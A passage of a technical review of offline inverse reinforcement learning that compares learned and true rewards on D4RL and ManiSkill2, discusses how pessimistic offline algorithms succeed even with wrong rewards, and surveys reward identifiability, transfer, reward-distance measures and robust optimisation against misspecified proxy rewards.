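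The largest difference is on Hammer, where SparseQL scored 117.2 with the learned reward and 71.3 with the true one. SparseQL probably optimised the true reward badly, because the final score uses that same hand-designed reward and a policy that optimised it well could not have scored so low. Azad and colleagues instead take results like this as a sign that rewards for complex tasks are hard to design by hand. Cloning scored 114.3, so the learned reward mostly avoided a drop in score that the true reward had caused. Door is better evidence for SR-Reward, because with f-DVL the true and learned rewards scored about the same there and both beat cloning by 20 points.

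Azad and colleagues also found that the two f-DVL policies chose similar actions on Door in states from 50 recorded trajectories. Two policies that each cloned the expert well would also choose similar actions.

### Harder tasks, fewer demonstrations and weaker ones

The three ManiSkill2 datasets contain no rewards, so Azad and colleagues could compare SR-Reward only with cloning.

| Task | Cloning | f-DVL, learned reward | SparseQL, learned reward |
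| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickCube | 91.8 | 88.8 | 96.7 |
| StackCube | 51.4 | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| TurnFaucet | 20.3 | 35.4 | 51.6 |

These scores combine success and speed. A failed attempt gets 0, and a success after $k$ of the 500 allowed steps gets $2-k/500$. The expert needs about 150 steps, which gives 1.7, and this value is scaled to 100. A score of 71 could therefore mean succeeding 71% of the time at the expert's speed, or succeeding every time in about 400 steps.

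The large gains on StackCube and TurnFaucet are the best evidence that SR-Reward's whole procedure can improve on cloning. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from the reward, because the procedure also differs from cloning in its offline algorithm and its use of noisy copies of the demonstrations.

Azad and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations on the D4RL tasks from 10 to 500. All the methods did worse with fewer demonstrations, and on the running tasks the true reward had no significant advantage at any dataset size. They conclude that SR-Reward can learn an informative reward from few demonstrations, and that performance declined because the offline algorithm needs more data. But the results would look the same if neither reward mattered much and every policy was mainly copying the data.

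Azad and colleagues tested the effect of data quality on the running tasks by adding trajectories from a half-trained policy to the expert ones. Policies trained with SR-Reward still did about as well as those trained with the true reward, and the extra data raised scores, especially on Walker2d. But SR-Reward treats every trajectory as expert behaviour, so its training includes no information about which half of the data is better. Because it matched the true reward without that information, this test also raises doubt about whether the true reward was adding much.

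### Reusing a saved reward

Yue and colleagues used a reward that CLARE had learned offline to train a new policy online in the real simulator. They report that the reward guided learning well and that training was more stable than with the true reward. They attribute this to CLARE's conservatism, which penalises risky behaviour. Success online is stronger evidence than a good offline score because an online learner can move far from the demonstrations. However, they show this result only in a plot. Azad and colleagues warn that SR-Reward could mislead an online learner that moves far from the demonstrations. CLARE's reward may be more reliable in that case because CLARE trains it on simulated runs of imperfect policies as well as on recorded data.

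Zeng and colleagues used Offline ML-IRL to learn a reward from a pool of expert and half-trained behaviour. They then used that reward to label every transition in a "replay" pool, which contains behaviour from many stages of a policy's training, and trained a policy on the labelled data with MOPO, an offline algorithm that plans in a learned world model. The policies did about as well as those trained when Offline ML-IRL learned a reward from each dataset directly. On the replay data, those directly trained policies had scored 9,237 on Half-Cheetah, 3,046 on Hopper and 3,995 on Walker2d. The reward was therefore still useful on transitions it had not been fitted to, but the experiment did not compare it with the true reward.

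### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much offline algorithms need the reward. They replaced the true rewards in 30 datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or their negatives. They trained about 16,000 agents across all their experiments.

On expert data for Walker2d and Half-Cheetah, all five of the tested algorithms could reach expert-level scores with the wrong rewards. SR-Reward's tests include both tasks.

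This also happens with non-expert data. The table gives scores on Hopper, where the robot has to move forward without falling. The first three rows use data from one half-trained policy, and the last three use replay data from many policies. ATAC is a strongly pessimistic algorithm, CQL is conservative Q-learning, and IQL (implicit Q-learning) learns values only from recorded actions.

| Data | Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
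| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-trained | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Half-trained | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Half-trained | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Replay | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Replay | CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

On the half-trained data, cloning scores 53.3 and ATAC with a reversed reward scores 38 points higher. On the replay data, the true reward gives ATAC a large advantage.

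Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. The column with falls removed shows that, on the replay data, IQL and CQL collapse after this deletion even with the true reward. Their low scores with wrong rewards are therefore weak evidence of how much they need the right one. ATAC's score with the true reward barely changes after the deletion, so its drop with wrong rewards does come from the reward.

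Wrong rewards also worked on some tasks for a simulated robot arm. Trained with CQL, the arm pressed a button in 88% of trials with the true reward and 94% with the reversed one. But its success at opening a door fell from 82% with the true reward to 7% with zero rewards and 0% with reversed ones.

One weakness of these results is that Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, and picked the setting with the best true score. Someone with only the wrong reward could not have done this.

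### How the data can replace the reward

Li and colleagues explain the effect by what pessimism does to the learner's problem. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, given a reward $\tilde r$, approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le 0,$$

where $c$ is 1 for state-action pairs missing from the data and 0 for the rest. The learner first has to stay within the data for the whole run, and the reward only chooses among the policies that do. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. If the data come from an optimal expert and leave only one way to stay inside them, every reward leads to the same policy.

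The three-state chain shows this with a reversed reward of −1 for each step from C. The expert's data contain only moves right, which are worth −8.1 from A, −9 from B and −10 from C. If a pessimistic algorithm gives every unrecorded move a value of −20, the learner goes right everywhere and earns the full true return of 8.1, even though its reward penalizes being in C. If the data also include one step in which an agent presses left in A and stays there, the reward affects the policy, because the learner can now choose between two recorded moves in A. Staying in A forever is worth 0 under the reversed reward, so the learner never leaves.

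Hopper data from half-trained policies leave a learner little choice in how to behave, because episodes end when the robot falls. Longer trajectories therefore tend to have higher returns, and a learner that tries to stay within the data also learns to stay upright. Half-Cheetah's data lack this bias because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. With non-expert Half-Cheetah data, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavior cloning.

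For IQL there is a simpler route to the same result. IQL trains its policy by weighted cloning:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

With a reward of zero everywhere, the correct $Q$ and $V$ are both zero, every weight is 1, and the formula becomes ordinary behavioural cloning. On Hopper's half-trained data the two scores are nearly equal (53.1 and 53.3), but on the replay data IQL did worse than cloning. Both algorithms in SR-Reward's tests build on ideas from IQL, so cloning's scores are a rough guide to what those algorithms might have achieved with no reward. On expert data, cloning's scores were already high.

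### Two details of SR-Reward's tests

Every 10,000 training steps, Azad and colleagues ran the current policy in the simulator for 25 episodes. A run of a million steps has 100 of these checks, or 2,500 episodes with true scores. From each run, they kept the policy with the highest average return, rather than the final policy, and scored it on 50 new episodes. The new episodes keep a lucky check from inflating the final score, but the choice of policy still depended on the true reward.

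Picking the best policy from a run can hide instability. If the policies' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points across 100 independent, exact checks, the best would score about 25 points above the average. Neighbouring policies resemble each other, so the real gain is probably smaller, but a run that peaked early and then collapsed would still look good.

The second detail is that the true-reward agents probably trained without the noisy copies of the demonstrations that SR-Reward adds to the learner's training data. Azad and colleagues describe these copies only as part of the SR-Reward algorithm, and the D4RL rewards belong to the original transitions. If the true-reward agents did train without the copies, the comparison changed both the reward and the training data, so the copies could account for some of the advantage on Hammer and Door. A fair comparison would give the true-reward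 agents the same copies, with the true reward reduced by the same factor.

### A stronger test

A substitution test would say more about the learned reward with six additions.

1. Train on a constant reward, using both zero and the dataset's average. The two can behave differently when episodes can end, because a positive constant favours longer ones.
2. Shuffle the learned rewards among the transitions. This keeps their scale and spread but breaks their connection to behaviour.
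3. Reverse the true reward to see whether the dataset is sensitive to rewards, and reverse the learned reward to see whether the method depends on it.
4. Give every policy the same training data, including any noisy or simulated samples.
5. Use data of mixed quality, on which the true reward clearly beats a reward of zero.
6. Fix the settings and the stopping point in advance, or choose them from the recorded data alone.

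With these in place, a natural measure is the share of the reward's benefit that the learned reward recovers:

$$\frac{J_{\text{learned}}-J_{\text{zero}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{zero}}},$$

where $J$ is the true return of a policy trained on each reward. On Hopper's replay data, ATAC scores 101.5 with the true reward and 65.7 with zero, so a learned reward that scored 80 would recover 40% of the benefit. On the half-trained data, zero beats the true reward and the fraction has no useful meaning. That dataset cannot test a learned reward with ATAC.

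Li and colleagues propose a related score for the dataset itself, based on the worst of the three wrong rewards:

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}}),\,0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. Taking $J^*$ as 100, ATAC's scores give about 12 for Hopper's half-trained data and 1.9 for its replay data. A high value means the data can do the reward's job. With ATAC, the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d have an infinite score, which makes them poor places to test a learned reward with that algorithm.

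### Who has run such controls

Researchers who learn rewards from comparisons of behaviour rather than demonstrations have adopted some of these controls. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) replaced the rewards in D4RL with zeros or the dataset average, and many algorithms still did surprisingly well. Performance fell sharply in a maze where the recorded agent travelled to random goals, since copying such data does not lead to any particular goal. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries zero, random and reversed rewards on each dataset, and treats a dataset as unsuitable if they work well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports true-reward and zero-reward scores for every task, and for most tasks the learned reward's score falls between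 them. It also warns that data can be too poor as well as too good, because it is hard to train a policy on purely random behaviour with any reward.

Without controls such as training with all rewards set to zero, it is easy to misread a result in which learned rewards beat the true reward. In *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies trained on rewards learned from human labels outperformed those trained on the true reward on some Hopper datasets. The paper suggests that the true reward may not support offline learning well. But in Li and colleagues' tests, policies trained with all-zero rewards also outperformed those trained on the true reward on one Hopper dataset, so the human labels may not have caused the improvement.

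*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) provides the most useful recent test for rewards learned from demonstrations. It uses mixed-quality data to compare four similarity rewards, each based on one demonstration. Two use optimal transport, one with a constraint on timing and one without. The third is the distance to the nearest expert state, and the fourth considers only expert states at the same stage of the trajectory. The first two columns of scores are totals over nine running datasets. ReBRAC is a stronger offline algorithm than IQL.

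| Reward | IQL | ReBRAC | ReBRAC, half-trained Half-Cheetah only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 709.1 | 796.2 | 65.6 |
| Optimal transport | 661.6 | 752.5 | 47.3 |
| Optimal transport with timing | 695.3 | 759.1 | 50.8 |
| Nearest expert state | 679.3 | 758.1 | 49.9 |
| Nearest state at the same stage | 708.7 | 758.9 | 44.5 |
| None (cloning) | 453.6 | 453.6 | 42.4 |

With IQL, policies trained on the best learned reward do as well as those trained on the true reward. With ReBRAC, policies trained on any of the four learned rewards score about 5% lower than those trained on the true reward, and at least 70% of each shortfall comes from the three Half-Cheetah datasets. On the Half-Cheetah data from a half-trained policy, the four learned rewards provide between 9% and 36% of the true reward's benefit, using cloning as a rough substitute for the zero-reward control. Even with the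 true reward, IQL scored only 5 points higher than cloning on that dataset, which left little room for a difference between rewards to appear. Whether a learned reward matches the true one therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

Dong and colleagues averaged each run's last four evaluations, which avoids picking a lucky peak. However, they tuned ReBRAC separately for each reward by its true score and took ReBRAC's true-reward results from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap.

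Dong and colleagues also tested the rewards online, on nine robot-arm tasks with two demonstrations each. The nearest-state reward, which had done as well as the others offline with ReBRAC, failed on every task. They explain that such a reward can give high scores to states that resemble some expert state but belong to the wrong stage of the task, such as the starting position. Optimal transport with timing succeeded in 50% of trials on average. Training on the true reward succeeded in only 21%, because that reward was sparse and gave the learner little guidance. So a learned reward can be better for training than the true one, but equal performance offline does not show which learned rewards will work well online.

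### Human data

Most of these demonstrations come from trained agents. Dong and colleagues also tested methods on four datasets of people controlling a simulated robotic hand, but the results reveal little about the rewards. On the pen task, IQL scored 69.9 with the true reward and between 66.7 and 72.3 with the learned ones, while cloning, which uses no reward, scored 71.0. On the other three tasks, every method scored below 4.

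*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) uses records of hospital patients and of students working with a tutoring program. Adding weaker demonstrations without ranking them by quality made the learned policies worse, whereas the same kind of mixing had not hurt SR-Reward on running robots. The quality of demonstrations may therefore matter more with human records than the D4RL results suggest.

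Islam also ran a classroom trial comparing two policies. The first, learned from student demonstrations, let students choose how to work on each problem and stepped in only when their choice differed from its own. The second was trained with rewards, using conservative Q-learning on a much larger set of past records. After adjustment for earlier test scores, students did significantly better on the final test with the first policy, which also overrode their choices less than half as often. The trial measured real learning instead of a simulator's score, but the policies differed in their data and algorithm as well as in whether they used a reward, so it is unclear which difference helped the students.

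## When does a learned reward capture what the expert wanted?

Two rewards can train equally good policies and still define different tasks. Equal scores on one dataset in one environment won't reveal the difference, but it can matter when someone changes the environment or optimises the reward harder. We therefore have to compare the rewards themselves, starting with how much of the true reward even unlimited demonstrations could determine.

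### What behaviour leaves open

The best-known ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The additions cancel along a run, as with AIRL's shaping term, so the ranking of policies stays the same in every environment. On the three-state chain, the true reward is 1 for each step taken from C. A potential of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere changes this to a reward of 0.9 for each step into C.

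Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which aspects of the reward each kind of data cannot determine. Their results assume unlimited data and an algorithm that knows how the data was generated.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| Choice probabilities of a soft-optimal expert | Potential shaping, and how a move's reward divides among its possible next states |
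| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Recorded runs of an optimal expert | The same, plus almost anything in states the expert never visits |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |

A soft-optimal expert's behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain this by comparing the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent action probabilities. The chain has six rewards, one for each state-action pair, but the expert's behaviour gives only three independent probabilities, so three numbers remain undetermined.

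An expert who always takes the best action reveals much less. For example, A, B and C could have values of 5, 3 and 1. Rewards of 2.3, 2.1 and 0.1 for going right produce exactly those values, and a reward of −2 for going left makes going right optimal everywhere. These rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly, even though C now has the lowest value on the chain.

Several rewards can fit the same data, which is harmless if they all lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most data sources determine the reward well enough to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from.

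### The same expert, different plans

To reward arriving in C, a network that takes the next state as input can assign 0.9 whenever that state is C. A network that takes only the state and action as input has to assign 0.9 to pressing *right* in B or C, and 0 otherwise. The economists' anchor method produced this second form when it set the reward for *left* to zero.

On the original chain, the two forms are identical. The table uses a rewired chain, where *left* leads towards C and *right* leads away from it. It compares three rewards for a new agent that starts in A and plans without an entropy bonus. All three rewards explain the same soft-optimal expert.

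| Reward | Plan on the original chain | Plan after rewiring | True return after rewiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | Go to C and stay | Go to C and stay | 8.1 |
| 0.9 for pressing *right* in B or C | Go to C and stay | Move back and forth between A and B | 0 |
| Log of the expert's action probabilities | Go to C and stay | Stay in A | 0 |

The second agent collects a reward of 0.9 each time it presses *right* in B, which now sends it back to A. An agent with the arrival form of the same reward would have gone to C. Whether a shaped reward transfers can therefore depend on the network's inputs.

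Giving the network the state, the action and the next state does not solve the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that if such a reward affects the data only through Q-values, the data do not constrain it at all wherever the transitions change. On the original chain, pressing *left* in C never leads back to C, so no demonstration constrains the reward for that transition. After the rewiring, that transition keeps an agent at the goal, and the network might give it a reward of 1 or −100.

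### What a second expert adds

Watching another expert with the same reward can show which reward is correct. Suppose this expert cares only about the immediate reward, so its discount factor is 0. Under the true reward, it presses *left* and *right* equally often in every state, because both actions give the same immediate reward. Under the reward for pressing *right*, it presses *right* 71% of the time in B and C. A few dozen observed choices would usually be enough to distinguish the two rewards.

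Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal experts determine their shared reward up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ in a suitable way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. When only the discount factor differs and there are two actions, the matrix $T_{\text{right}}-T_{\text{left}}$ must have rank $|\mathcal S|-1$, where $T_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$. For the chain, this matrix is

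$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&0\\-1&0&1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row is the second minus the first, so the rank is 2, which is enough. The chain and its rewired version also satisfy the general condition, even with equal discount factors.

But the theorem assumes exact probabilities. If the two experts have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the second expert's choice probabilities under the true reward and under the reward for pressing *right* differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Telling the two rewards apart would take tens of thousands of observed choices. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated transitions can also change the rank, and they give a separate condition for that case.

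Rolland and colleagues prove that when an environment has an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and the other variables, some preferences cannot be inferred from any number of experts. If a driver enjoys sunshine equally on every route, that enjoyment never affects the choice of route, so nobody can infer it from the driver's trips. They also note that transfer doesn't require full identification, and give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts produces an optimal policy in a third environment.

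A deadline can provide the information that a second expert would. An expert considers later steps when it chooses early in an episode, but on the last step nothing follows except any terminal reward. Cao and colleagues show that this difference between steps can determine a reward that stays the same throughout the episode. Under their conditions, three-step episodes starting in A are long enough to determine the reward on the chain, provided the terminal reward is known and there are enough recordings to estimate the expert's choices at each step.

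All of these results assume a soft-optimal expert with a known entropy weight. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an exactly optimal expert in several environments. According to Cao and colleagues, well-chosen environments can determine a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant.

### AIRL's transfer theorem

AIRL needs only one expert because it restricts the reward term $g$ to depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ then recovers the true reward and the shaping term $h$ recovers the value function, each up to a constant. The proof assumes that training has reached its optimum, transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is "decomposable".

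Two states are linked if an agent can reach either of them in one step from the same starting point. The environment is decomposable, as the last condition requires, if these links connect all its states. The chain meets this condition because A leads to A or B, which links A and B, and B leads to A or C, which links A and C.

A learned reward can fail to capture what the expert wanted in an environment with a hub, H, and two rooms, X and Y. From H the agent enters either room, and from either room it always returns to H. H links X to Y because the agent can choose between them there, but no state links H to a room by offering a choice between the two. Suppose the true rewards are 1 in X and 0 in Y and H, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding 1 to the reward in H and subtracting $1/0.9\approx1.11$ from the reward in each room doesn't change behaviour, because each visit to H leads to a room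 one step later, where the discounted subtraction cancels the addition. But if a new environment lets the agent wait in H, the altered reward makes waiting forever worth 10 and repeatedly visiting X worth 4.74, so the agent waits and earns no true reward.

Cao and colleagues found that the original theorem is imprecise about the role of actions. An environment with random transitions and only one action can have all its states linked, but watching an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its preferences. Their corrected version also covers random transitions, if each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

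We can also test whether any state-only reward fits the expert. If both actions in a state give the same reward, the expert's preference between them must come from the values of the next states. On the chain, the log-odds of going right are then $0.9(V_B-V_A)$ in A, $0.9(V_C-V_A)$ in B and $0.9(V_C-V_B)$ in C, so the log-odds in B must equal the sum of the other two. The soft-optimal expert passes this test, with log-odds of 0.71 in A, 1.74 in B and 1.03 in C. Up to a constant, the true reward is the only state-only reward that explains these log-odds.

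Restricting the reward to states means it cannot favor gentle motor commands. The crawling ant example shows that a state-only reward can transfer, but the theorem does not guarantee transfer for a neural network trained on limited data.

### Carrying estimation errors into a new environment

Even if an outside assumption determines which reward to recover, the estimate will contain errors. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how these errors affect planning in a new environment. The data are expert transitions from a source environment and reward-free transitions from a target environment, both fixed in advance. As in GenPQR, the anchor is a known average reward in each state.

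The obvious approach, called modular, estimates the source reward first and then plans with it in the target. Any leftover error in solving the source's Bellman equation carries over directly into the target reward. The coupled approach instead solves both sets of Bellman equations as one min-max problem, using test functions to detect where the equations fail.

A one-number example shows why this helps. Suppose the source equation is $q=1+0.9q$, whose solution is 10, but training stops at 9.5. Putting 9.5 into the right-hand side gives 9.55, so the two sides differ by 0.05. Dividing that difference by $1-0.9$ gives 0.5, exactly the gap between 9.5 and 10. The coupled solution includes a correction of this kind, so a small leftover error no longer directly affects the target. However, coupling can't correct an error in the coefficient itself. If the coefficient estimated from the data is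 0.89 instead of 0.9, the corrected answer is about 9.1.

Hao and colleagues tested both approaches on a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and entropy weight. They used 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. The results below are averaged over ten datasets, with ten training seeds for each, and the columns correspond to three target entropy weights.

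| Measure | Method | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error in target state values | Modular | 83.4 | 72.8 | 22.6 |
| Squared error in target state values | Coupled | 6.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Return lost by the policy | Modular | 0.171 | 0.0595 | 0.0554 |
| Return lost by the policy | Coupled | 0.168 | 0.0570 | 0.0546 |

Coupling removed most of the error in the values but only 1% to 4% of the policy's loss. A policy depends on how actions compare within a state, and large errors in the values can leave that comparison almost unchanged. The method also takes the anchor as given, so on the rewired chain, even a perfect estimate of the wrongly anchored reward would keep the agent away from C.

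### Measuring the distance between rewards

Plain correlation is a poor way to compare rewards because shaping changes it. Over the chain's six state-action pairs, the true reward and the reward for pressing *right* have a correlation of only 0.25, although they produce the same behaviour there. Two newer measures remove harmless differences, such as shaping, before comparing rewards.

EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), replaces each reward with

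$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\left[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\right].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Any potential cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation $c$ between the two adjusted rewards and defines their distance as $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, which also doesn't depend on scale or added constants. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

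EPIC does not use the environment's transitions, so it ignores only shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transitions. With uniform sampling, the distance between the true reward and the reward for pressing *right* is 0.62. This large distance is a useful warning for anyone planning to change the chain's transitions. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most proportional to the distance. The bound is weaker if an optimal policy often makes transitions that the sampling distribution rarely includes.

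*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that use the transitions. One version replaces each reward with a vector of its advantages under a fixed policy, scales each vector to length 1 and measures the distance between them. If the policy always presses *right*, both rewards give advantages of −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9 for pressing *left* on the original chain, so their distance is 0. On the rewired chain, the same policy gives a distance of 1.17 out of a maximum of 2.

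STARC distances give an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a small distance rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that optimising one reward could do badly on the other. The bounds hold only for the environment used to calculate the distance. Calculating the distance also requires the true reward, so it can be used to check a method on a benchmark but not on a task where the reward is unknown.

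### Small average error, large loss

A learned reward can be accurate on the data and still lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose a single decision has three actions, with the true and learned rewards below.

| Action | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward has an average absolute error of 0.002 on the data and a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward. But the best policy for the learned reward always picks action 3 and earns 0 instead of 1.

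The general argument takes one line. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward $r$, $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the learned reward $\hat r$, and $\varepsilon$ the average error on the data. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the learned reward,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\pi^*}|r-\hat r|+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}|r-\hat r|\ \le\ (K^*+\hat K)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $K^*$ and $\hat K$ are the largest factors by which each policy picks an action more often than the data do. Here they are 2 and 1,000, so the bound is about 2 even though $\varepsilon$ is tiny. If action 3 were missing from the data, no level of accuracy on the data would help.

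Conservative offline algorithms reduce the loss by limiting how far the policy can depart from the data. For example, if the policy can pick each action at most ten times as often as it appears in the data, it can pick action 3 at most 1% of the time and loses only 0.01. The same learned reward could therefore pass an offline test and fail online, where the learner has no such limit.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

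Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build this limit into the objective. They use a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy reward has a correlation $c$ with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy but may be wrong in any way elsewhere. Their method trains the policy to do well under the worst-case reward among all those that have this correlation with the proxy.

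The worst case has a closed form. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference behaviour, the policy's guaranteed return is

$$c\,\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]^2}.$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's occupancies are from those of the reference policy. In the three-action example, always picking action 3 has a divergence of 999 and a guaranteed return of −2.99, while always picking action 1 has a divergence of 1 and a guaranteed return of 0.90. Maximizing the objective therefore rules out always picking action 3, even though its learned reward is twice as high.

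Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid world and language-model training, with five random seeds each. The proxies were simplified or mistaken rewards, not rewards learned from demonstrations. The pandemic proxy, for example, left out political cost. The method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, ORPO, which penalises the same divergence for a single proxy, and its returns under the true reward were competitive with ORPO's. The better worst-case returns are partly due to the method's design, since it optimises worst-case return and ORPO does not.

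A broader test drew 1,000 alternative rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic tasks. The method had the highest average return and the lowest variance over much of the range of correlations. But someone has to choose $c$ without knowing the true reward, and if the real correlation is lower than $c$, the guarantee no longer applies.

ORPO also estimates the divergence with a discriminator that compares the current policy with the reference policy, which requires new runs in the environment. Liu and colleagues found that training this discriminator for longer significantly reduced the time the policy spent on unfamiliar state-action pairs. So a method for using an imperfect reward safely can depend on the same kind of discriminator that makes adversarial imitation hard to train.

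### Experts who are not rational in the assumed way

All the identification results assume that the algorithm knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that this cannot be learned from behaviour alone. The expert who always goes right on the chain may be rational and want to be in C, or it may hate being in C and always choose the worst available action. Both explanations predict every recorded step. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations would not distinguish between the two, because reversing both the goal and the way of choosing adds almost no complexity.

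Less extreme mistakes can also mislead. Suppose someone chooses a prize worth 1 to them now over a prize worth 5 in ten steps' time. With a discount factor of 0.8, this is rational, since the later prize is worth only 0.54 now. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the later prize is worth less than $1/0.9^{10}\approx2.9$ when received. If both kinds of prize were available immediately, the analyst's system would choose three small ones over the large one, although the person would prefer the large one.

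In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture how human preferences relate to behaviour. They provide formal tools for working out how robust a given IRL model is to wrong assumptions about behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies how far a reward can be identified from the behaviour of people who do not discount by the same factor at every step.

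The data can sometimes reveal that the model is wrong, but only if the algorithm restricts which rewards it accepts. Suppose an expert on the chain means to go right but presses left by mistake 10% of the time in every state. The log-odds of going right are then 2.2 in all three states. No state-only reward can fit this behavior, because it would require one of the log-odds to equal the sum of the other two. A reward that can also depend on the action would fit the mistakes perfectly.

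### Learning from several imperfect experts

A method can avoid modelling a demonstrator's mistakes by assuming only a limit on how much they reduce the return. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does this for several demonstrators, keeping every reward under which each demonstrator $k$ comes within a stated limit $\varepsilon_k$ of the best possible return. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

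The paper proves two results about what remains. The measure is how far the unseen optimal policy could fall short under any reward still in the set. In the first result, this gap is at most

$$\min_k\left(\|d_k-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon_k\right),$$

where $d_k$ and $d^*$ are the normalised occupancies of demonstrator $k$ and the optimal policy. The full theorem also allows weighted mixtures of demonstrators. A nearly optimal demonstrator therefore makes the gap small. The second result needs no such demonstrator. It requires that every badly wrong reward conflict with at least one demonstrator's limit, which becomes more likely as the group covers more of the task.

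A grid world with 400 cells and 20 teleportation portals tests both cases. In the first, each demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, until the twentieth knows them all. In the second, each knows only one portal. The table shows how far the optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, alongside the same measure for a maximum entropy method that uses the same data.

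| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method gives higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often. When each portal is used by only one of the twenty demonstrators, most of the data show people walking past it. The feasible-set method does not weight behavior by how often it occurs, so one demonstrator's knowledge of a portal can rule out rewards that the other nineteen demonstrators' data would allow.

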